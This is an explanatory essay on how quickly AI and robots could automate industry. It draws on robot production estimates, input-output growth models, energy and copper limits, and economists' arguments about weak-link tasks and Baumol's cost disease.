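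The robots used commercially in large numbers do much narrower jobs. Amazon uses more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses. Waymo's driverless cars operate in over ten American cities, and driverless trucks carry ore at a growing number of mines. Four-legged robots do inspections and surveillance, and the cheapest cost about $1,600. Epoch AI reports that most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. There is strong evidence that machines can move around and carry things in ordinary workplaces, but very little evidence that general-purpose robots can do manual work well enough to justify their cost.

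While people and robots share the work, they will often have to share space, which can be dangerous when the robots walk. Current humanoids use powerful motors to stay balanced, and if they fall, their legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. Larger robots are more dangerous because a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized one. Factories can put robots behind barriers, as they have long done with industrial arms, but then a robot can't simply replace one member of a human team.

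### Wear and repair

Lee regards durability as another major obstacle. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee thinks a robot would make no economic sense if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out.

How long robots last also determines how many can be in use at once. Suppose factories make 10 million a year. If each robot lasts ten years, the fleet can grow to 100 million, but if each lasts three months, it can never exceed 2.5 million, because by then every new robot replaces an old one.

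Repairs use up labour as well. If every 100 hours of robot work led to 10 hours of repairs by other robots, the robots would spend a tenth of their time maintaining one another. At 100 hours of repairs, they would have no time left for anything else. A robot whose parts another robot could swap in a few minutes might therefore be more useful than a more graceful one that needed a specialist to repair it.

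Cotra asked Lee whether, if robot bodies were good enough and production doubled every year, he would accept extrapolating that trend to the number of robots that self-sufficient AI requires. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs would then fall fairly predictably, but not that reliability would improve predictably. He said that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

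Some of the difficulty may come from building robots with steel and plastic. Lee compares robots to aircraft, which outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Matching the human body's endurance and ability to heal might require a different technology that takes decades to develop. This is part of why he thinks self-sufficient AI might never arrive. The objection is weaker if factories can do without humanlike bodies. They already depend on machines that can't heal, but human mechanics maintain those machines, and robots would have to be able to take over that work.

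### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Even with good robots, AI might not know how to run the most complicated factories. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know small facts that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong.

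Cotra answered that companies could make money by automating this work, so they would train AI on it while the workers were still there. Cotra also said AI might become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Binder added that desk jobs depend on unwritten knowledge too, so an AI that could do all remote work would already have to be good at picking it up. Once one copy of an AI had learned how a machine behaved, every other copy could have the same knowledge.

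Lee wasn't sure chip companies had much reason to try. They have probably automated most of the routine work already, and replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries without making the machines run much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the United States struggles to find enough trained people for new chip factories. Cotra agreed that the large profits would come from opening more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee accepted that this would be profitable, and suggested that the real obstacle might be the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America.

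That last point arguably supports Cotra's view. If expertise limits the number of chip factories, a company whose AI had that expertise could build as many as it had equipment for. Lee's thought experiment also removes all the experts at once, whereas an AI would probably spend years working alongside them. But the AI would need the experts' cooperation to learn from them, and they may not want to train their replacement. Learning by trial and error would also be slow, because a chip goes through hundreds of steps over several weeks, and a mistake in an early step may not show up until the end. If the experts disappeared before AI had learned from them, Lee's estimate of decades might be roughly right for people, and AI would face the same delays in testing.

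### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects most companies to avoid general-purpose robots because simpler ones are cheaper and last longer. A robot bolted to the floor might do 90% of a job, with a person bringing it boxes of parts so it doesn't have to walk. As robots improve, their share might rise to 95% or 99%, but the job would still need a person. People would also continue to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

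*Toward deep automation* explains why specialised machines are hard to beat in mass production. A product might take 1,000 movements to make. A factory could use general-purpose robots that each perform all 1,000, or pass the product along a line of 1,000 simple devices that make one movement each. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line costs as much as ten robots but produces as much as 10,000 robots would.

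This suggests that a fully automated factory would contain few humanoids. It also explains why the remaining human jobs are hard to eliminate, since they vary too much for a simple device or come up too rarely to be worth designing one for. Lee therefore thinks humanoids are the best sign of whether robots can replace people altogether. If other robots improved quickly but few companies bought humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

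Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining jobs. She thinks training robots on a broad range of physical tasks could do for manual work what broad training did for writing and programming.

Automating the last 1% of labour matters much more for self-sufficiency than for output. If machines did 99% of the labour behind each product, the same workforce could make up to 100 times as much, given enough machines and materials. But if the workers then disappeared, production might still stop. So someone could agree with Lee that people will remain essential for fifty years and still expect AI to transform industry long before that.

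### How quickly could factories make the robots?

In an April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because it started from almost nothing and few buyers wanted the robots for productive work. Output of robotic arms was far higher, at about 570,000, but had been doubling only every eight years.

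They looked at industries that had faced an urgent rise in demand, mostly in wartime, to see how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became useful. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand rose.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
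| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable historical cases. They imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 raises it to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold a year, which would bring output to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year after three years.

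They then checked this against what it takes to build a robot. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a Western car plant can take six to ten months. Tesla's Shanghai factory produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Building factories would therefore take up much of 2028.

Parts are a tighter limit, especially the reducers that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at each joint. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids if no other industry buys any. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied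 it, each robot might need three or more times as many reducers.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold. Taking both factories and parts into account, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

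Even 10 million robots a year would replace only a small part of the human workforce at first. If each robot matched a person's speed and worked 168 hours a week, a year's production would do the work of about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, or about 2% of the people who do physical work if there are two billion of them. Even on this fairly optimistic schedule, people directed by AI would still do most of the world's physical work in the early 2030s.

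Benjamin Todd's estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up* is far higher. He calculated that converted car factories could be making a billion robots a year in under five years. One reader objected that some factories would keep making cars because people would still want them. The supply of parts is a bigger problem, because a billion of the humanoids in Epoch AI's study would need about 2,000 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes now. Todd's figure therefore requires a different design or an extraordinary expansion of the suppliers.

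Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers carry out the whole expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. Their figures are therefore too low if AI can find substitutes for scarce parts or plan factories much better than people can. A shortage of workers is unlikely to limit production. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which 40,000 people could build and 40,000 to 120,000 could operate. AI could train and direct that many people long before it had robots to replace them, but the workers would still have to install the machinery and get it working.

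## How fast could a fully automated industry double in size?

Once machines do all the work in mines, factories and power plants, industry can grow as fast as its machines can build more machines. The simplest way to estimate that speed is to compare the value of an industry's physical capital (its buildings, machines and other equipment) with the value it produces in a year.

Forethought calculates a doubling time for American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. (The paper has "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, evidently by mistake, since American businesses own about $27 trillion of capital in total.) If manufacturers made only new capital, they would need about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to make as much as they already have.

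This simple doubling time is correct only if new machines sit idle until there are enough of them to double the stock. If each machine starts work immediately, capital grows at a continuous rate of 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar start from the simple estimate of a two-year doubling time. They note that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but expect this to matter little. The estimate also leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making capital, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for that. They also suggest that much better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. This last adjustment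 changes the estimate most and has the weakest evidence.

Binder explains why the American economy grows at only 2% a year if factories can copy themselves this quickly. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them.

In their second method, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay back a price of $100,000 in five months.

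But that price covers only a small share of the factory that made the robot. If a company normally spreads a factory's cost over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. To double the number of robots in five months, the company would also have to build each factory in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems stop mattering much at a doubling time of about two years, so they estimate one to two years. They then allow for AI replacing the engineers and managers who account for perhaps half of a robot's cost, which brings the estimate back to about a year or less.

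They rightly put less weight on this method, because it values the robot's work at a human wage. An extra robot adds very little output in a factory that already has enough workers. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, yet he estimates that industry as a whole would take about a year to double, because robots are only a small part of what it would have to copy.

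### What each industry needs from the others

Manufacturers can't double their output without more ore, electricity and buildings, so the capital in mining, power generation and construction has to double too. *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes the whole supply chain into account when it estimates the economy's *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with fixed technology if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate.

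An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines and the other puts up buildings. The table shows what each industry needs in order to produce one unit a year.

| Needed for each unit of yearly output | Machinery | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up as parts | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Machines in the capital stock | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Buildings in the capital stock | 0.7 | 0.6 |

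A tenth of the machines wear out each year, and the buildings last forever. Suppose the economy makes 200 machines and 100 buildings a year:

1. Parts take 40 machines in the machinery industry and 40 in construction, which leaves 120.
2. The two industries hold 200 machines between them, so 20 go to replace worn-out ones. That leaves 100 to add to the stock, an increase of 50%.
3. The industries also hold 200 buildings. The 100 new ones are an increase of 50% too.

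Everything can therefore grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, doubling in 1.4 years. The fastest steady growth comes from the mix of output in which nothing runs short before anything else. With a different mix, one product would hold back the other. If the economy made 150 machines and 150 buildings, its stock of buildings could grow by 77% a year but its stock of machines by only 23%, and many of the new buildings would stand empty. With 240 machines and 60 buildings, machines could grow by 68% but buildings by only 29%.

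With hundreds of industries, finding this mix takes matrix algebra. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output, and let three tables *A*, *D* and *B* give the inputs, the replacements for worn-out capital and the capital stock that each unit of output requires. If everything grows at the same rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Rearranging gives (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Bx* = *x*/*g*, where *I* is the identity matrix. So *x* is an eigenvector of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*, which means that multiplying *x* by this matrix scales every output in *x* by the same number, called the eigenvalue. The growth rate *g* is 1 divided by that eigenvalue.

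In the two-industry economy, the eigenvalues are 2 and about 0.14. The larger one is the number of years the economy would need to make a second copy of all its capital if the new capital stood idle, and its reciprocal is the growth rate, 0.5 per year. The smaller one would imply a growth rate of 7.2, but only if one industry had negative output. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, when all industries depend on one another, only the largest eigenvalue corresponds to positive output in every industry, so it gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

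Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes tables of what each industry buys from the others, most recently for 2017. It also estimates how much capital each industry holds and how quickly that capital wears out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and structures lose 2–4%. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry depends on them.

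Construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5% in the resulting economy, and machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Binder measures physical output, and GDP might grow at a very different rate because manufactured goods would become much cheaper.

### From 0.85 to 0.32

If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year. If factories ran day and night, with realistic breaks for maintenance, it could grow at 0.85. The Census Bureau calls this emergency use because it resembles wartime production. With no breaks, the rate would be 1.38. Binder expects robot factories to run somewhere between emergency and non-stop use. The table shows how each correction lowers the growth rate.

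| | Present hours | Emergency use | Non-stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With worse ores and costlier energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

**Robots and computing.** In Binder's model, a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time people. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of a data centre, and does the thinking for about 130 workers. The figure of 130 comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

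If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the growth rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with his own numbers. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

**Ores and energy.** Miners use the best deposits first, so later ones need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Binder doubles the capital that mining and drilling require, partly to represent the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

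Construction lags slow growth because the materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. If an economy is growing at rate *g* and new capital takes τ years to start working, the economy must commit *e*^(*g*τ) times as much capital for each unit of output. A six-month lag on all new capital cuts growth in the two-industry economy from 0.5 to 0.41 per year. The extra capital needed shrinks as growth slows, so the lag never stops growth completely.

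Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average lag corresponds to about a year of construction. Raising the lags to six months and two years, respectively, would reduce the 0.79 in the table to 0.46, before accounting for worse ores.

**Consumption.** After the first three corrections, an economy that reinvested everything could double in 1.2 years at emergency use, or nine months with non-stop operation. But people will want to consume some of the output. Economists often calculate how much with the Ramsey model, in which a planner trades consumption now against consumption later and chooses a growth rate of

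(*g* − ρ) / η

Here *g* is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures how much less the planner values the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting ρ to 0.1 and η to 1.5 reproduces Binder's results to within rounding. The economy in his model then grows at a rate of 0.32 to 0.57 a year and doubles every 1.2 to 2.2 years. With compounding, the lower rate is about 38% a year.

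Nobody knows how much people would save. Binder thinks competition would push savings up, and gives an example of two equally large countries that could both grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will be producing more than twice as much as the second after two years. That lead would matter much more to governments preparing for war than to people who want a higher standard of living.

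The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder also looked at 17 other rich countries, using coarser tables and assuming free labour. He excluded Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data, and growth rates in the rest ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The same method gave 0.54 for the United States.

### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of products. Today's economy makes far too few machines and too little metal, so the first doubling would take longer.

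In a simplified version of the transition, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. According to Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, total output would double in about five years if investors contributed 13% of GDP, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they contributed 0.1%. Halving the contribution would delay that doubling by only about one doubling time of the automated sector, because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output.

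The more detailed version follows 71 industries, with a planner who chooses the best investments at every moment while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because so little of today's output goes to them. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries to grow because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses their output to measure how far the whole economy has grown.

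Utilities take 2.4 years to double for the first time, assuming emergency use, no construction lags and no growth in consumption. The second doubling takes another 1.4 years and the third another 1.1. The figures in the table include construction lags and a limit on how much of GDP the planner can invest.

| Share of GDP invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
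| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Investing more than about 70% of GDP hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. The planner can't gain much by converting existing buildings and equipment either. Most are housing or make things people still need, so scrapping the rest for parts saves a few months at most.

With half of GDP invested and a half-year lag, utilities double in 4.3 years and again in the next 2.3. So even after machines can do every job, energy production might take several years of heavy investment to double. Robots would multiply much faster because there are so few to begin with. In the emergency-use scenario, there are more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

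A real transition would probably be slower than the planner's, because the planner knows exactly which industries will run short and never builds a factory in the wrong place. Real investors would disagree about how good the robots were and how long demand would last. Binder also notes that his model starts with a mature automated economy, and that early construction projects may take longer while robots are still learning the work. But companies may have built many robots and machine tools before the last jobs are automated, which would give the transition a head start.

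### Possible and likely growth

Binder argues that once labour is automated, no combination of scarce resources and construction lags can bring growth down to the few percent that most economists expect. He concludes that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen.

The calculation supports the claim that industry could physically double every year or two using existing production methods, if machines can do all the work at roughly the costs Binder assumes. Someone who accepts full automation but doubts this growth rate has to explain why people would choose not to invest, or identify an input missing from the tables.

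But the calculation assumes full automation and provides no evidence that it will happen. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum and commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, since an explosion also requires capable robots and governments that permit the factories.

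Input-output tables have a good record at the job they were designed for. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the 1950 economy was not very different from the one in his tables. Nobody has tested the method on an economy growing by 40% or 80% a year, in which every industry would have to find sites, suppliers and water for new plants much faster than it does now.

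### Advanced chips

One reader of the series objected that chip production is so complex and slow to expand that industry might not be able to double its output of advanced chips every year, however much it spent.

Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumes, and that manufacturers could make up for long delays by starting more factories earlier. He admitted that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his model.

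The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder's model gives each of the 398 smaller ones the average capital per dollar of output for its group. If chip factories need far more equipment than the rest of their group, the model will understate their needs. Chips can also hold up growth even if they account for very little of the total cost, because a robot is useless without a controller.

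In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel predicts that by 2030 the main limit on AI chip production will be the supply of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Patel thinks their supply could limit new AI computing capacity to about 200 gigawatts a year.

Whether that would slow an industrial explosion depends on how much computing each AI worker needs. Binder's servers use about 12 kilowatts each, so 200 gigawatts would power nearly 17 million of them, enough to replace about 2.2 billion workers. At that rate, lithography machines would hardly limit growth for the first few doublings. If each AI worker needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within Carlsmith's range, a year's chips would replace only about 22 million workers, and the shortage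 would be severe.

Binder acknowledges in his reply that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a great deal, but he expects them to fall quickly. They may well do so, since the price of running AI at a given level of ability has been dropping fast. However, that fall would depend on further technical progress, which his calculation is supposed not to assume.

### Energy

Oil is the only natural resource Binder expects to run seriously short. Producers have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and doubling the capital stock only twice, to four times its current size, would use up most of the rest. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

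The alternative is to run everything on electricity from other sources. The table shows Binder's growth rates for emergency use, before accounting for construction lags and consumption. The solar and nuclear figures use projected costs for 2030.

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
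| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Electrification slows growth because solar farms and nuclear plants require a lot of capital. An economy that doubles every year has to pay for a power plant many years before the plant delivers most of its electricity.

This makes Binder's main range of 0.59 to 0.95 look too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. At emergency use, his allowance for worse ores and costlier energy lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70, whereas complete electrification lowers it to 0.45 or 0.50. Construction lags then reduce growth by roughly another sixth, to about 0.4, so the economy would double in about 1.7 years. This fits Binder's later statement that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

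Consumption lengthens the doubling time further. With the same ρ and η as before, the growth rate drops from 0.4 to about 0.2, so the economy doubles every three and a half years. That is still about ten times as fast as rich economies grow now, but much slower than doubling every year.

Even the solar figure is optimistic in one respect, because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which can't carry a power grid through the night. More storage would require more capital and slow growth further. Cheaper panels and batteries would speed growth up, and engineers could also design panels differently, prioritizing speed of construction over a 25-year lifespan.

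### Copper

Most metals are less of a problem than oil. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, and iron, the main material in machines and large buildings, is plentiful. Binder calculates that if all copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, growth at emergency use would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

Declining ore quality affects copper more than any other metal. A tonne of typical ore contained about 20 kilograms of copper in 1900 and contains about 5 kilograms now. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings and equipment. Doubling the capital stock with the same methods would therefore require about another 800 million tonnes, and Binder estimates that the copper content of ore would fall to 3.7 kilograms per tonne. In an economy five times as large as today's, it would fall to 2.5 kilograms,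 and mines would need about twice as much capital for each tonne of copper.

Growth much beyond that runs into a harder limit on copper. An economy ten times the size of today's that used copper as we do now would need about 7 billion tonnes more, while estimates of the world's copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are 5 or 6 billion tonnes. When ore contains less than about one kilogram of copper per tonne, most of the copper is locked inside ordinary minerals instead of forming grains that a mine can separate out, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. At Binder's emergency-use rate with full reinvestment, tenfold growth would take less than four years once the economy had the right mix of industries.

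Industry would have to use aluminium for most of its wiring long before then. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which would be inconvenient inside a robot's arm but acceptable in most factories.

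## Could the remaining human tasks and other bottlenecks keep growth slow?

Estimates that industry could double every year or two assume that machines can do all the work. If machines could do only 90% of it, growth might be much slower, because the jobs left to people would limit the gains from automating the rest. Many economists expect this to hold down AI's effects for decades.

### Baumol's cost disease

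In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. As farming and manufacturing became more efficient, their share of GDP fell, while the share of many services, where productivity grows slowly, rose. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply it to AI and warn that essential tasks that are hard to improve may determine how fast the economy grows.

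Suppose half of all spending goes on manufactured goods, where productivity rises by 10% a year, and half on care, where it doesn't rise at all. Productivity across the economy grows by 5% a year at first. As goods get cheaper, people devote a smaller share of their spending to them. By the time that share has fallen to a tenth, overall growth is down to 1%, even though productivity in manufacturing is still rising by 10% a year.

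Something similar has already happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%.

Coey (2025) points out that slow overall growth is compatible with AI transforming large parts of the economy and greatly raising living standards. In the example, goods could become a thousand times cheaper while measured growth fell towards zero.

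### What happens when machines do 90% of the work

The strength of the effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people switch to something when it gets cheaper relative to an alternative. If a 1% fall in its relative price makes people use 0.5% more of it relative to the alternative, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on whatever gets cheaper, as in Baumol's cost disease.

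An economy might have ten equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Its total output would then be the harmonic mean of the ten outputs, the average Benjamin Jones used for research.

1. AI makes nine of the tasks free and unlimited. Total output rises to 10 and can't go higher, because the tenth task still has an output of 1.
2. All the workers move to the tenth task, which raises its output to 10. Total output rises to 100.
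3. AI takes over the tenth task as well. The ceiling disappears, and output depends on how fast the machines can multiply.

Most of this would happen even if the nine tasks didn't become unlimited. If AI made them a hundred times as productive and no workers switched tasks, total output would still rise 9.2-fold.

In general, if people still do a share *h* of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, the ceiling is (1/*h*)^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay put and (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ)) when they all move to the remaining tasks. The table gives both ceilings for *h* = 10%.

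| Elasticity | Highest possible output, workers stay | Highest possible output, workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 2,150 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Economists disagree about which row is right. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87, based on how easily American firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti argue that such figures are too high for this purpose, because they include cases where a firm moves a whole task from a worker to a machine. The elasticity between tasks, when each is still done the same way, must be lower. That is a good reason to take the first row seriously, and the lower elasticity reduces the ceiling a lot.

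But even a low ceiling limits only how far output can rise, and output could still reach it quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in one year is at least 30% above its previous peak. A 27-fold rise would meet that standard if it took less than about twelve and a half years. Spread over a century, the same rise would mean growth of only 3.4% a year.

### Why economists' forecasts are so far apart

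Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed economic models of AI in 2020 and found results ranging from a moderate acceleration of growth to infinite output in finite time, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. The results depend largely on how well machines can replace labour and whether AI also automates research.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gives one of the lowest estimates. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. MIT Sloan puts the corresponding rise in GDP at about 1%.

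Acemoglu estimates the gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving in those tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* traces the share to two studies. One estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and the other suggested that using it would be worthwhile in 23% of those, which gives 4.6%. A gain of 0.66% then implies an average saving of about 14%.

The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, but the result depends almost entirely on the share of tasks. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks at half the cost, this method would give 25%. The 20% figure also dates from 2023, and AI can do much more now. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got about 0.7 percentage points a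 year, roughly ten times his figure.

Jones and Tonetti argue that the main benefit of automation is moving tasks from people to machines, because machines improve at their tasks faster. Across American private business, the difference in their rates of improvement is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

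They treat tasks as "weak links", so the scarcest one limits total output. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of GDP. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited output from all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

That last figure assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work do no other work. If they all took manual jobs and doubled the labour there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, even without extra equipment. This is still far less than the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed human labour. They expect most of that gain to come from better instruction and management.

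Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future twice, letting automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. In the first simulation, machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

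In the first simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task. After that, growth explodes if they can. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

These simulations rely on shaky estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

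Both simulations rely on past rates of automation, which is a bigger problem for anyone using them as forecasts. Neither describes a world in which AI learns to do every desk job within a few years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that automation will come sooner and, partly for that reason, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups differ mainly because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint. Both explanations seem right, since weak links matter for as long as they last, and the groups also disagree about how long they will last.

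Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that machines that could do every human task might well speed up growth, but that the large gains won't come until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

### How fast the last tasks go

Weak links also imply that automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automated tasks become free, and workers always move to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over another 1% of all tasks each year, growth starts slowly and then becomes extremely fast.

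| Share of tasks left to people, from the start to the end of the year | Growth in that year |
|---|---|
| 100% to 99% | 2% |
| 50% to 49% | 4% |
| 20% to 19% | 11% |
| 10% to 9% | 23% |
| 5% to 4% | 56% |
| 2% to 1% | 300% |

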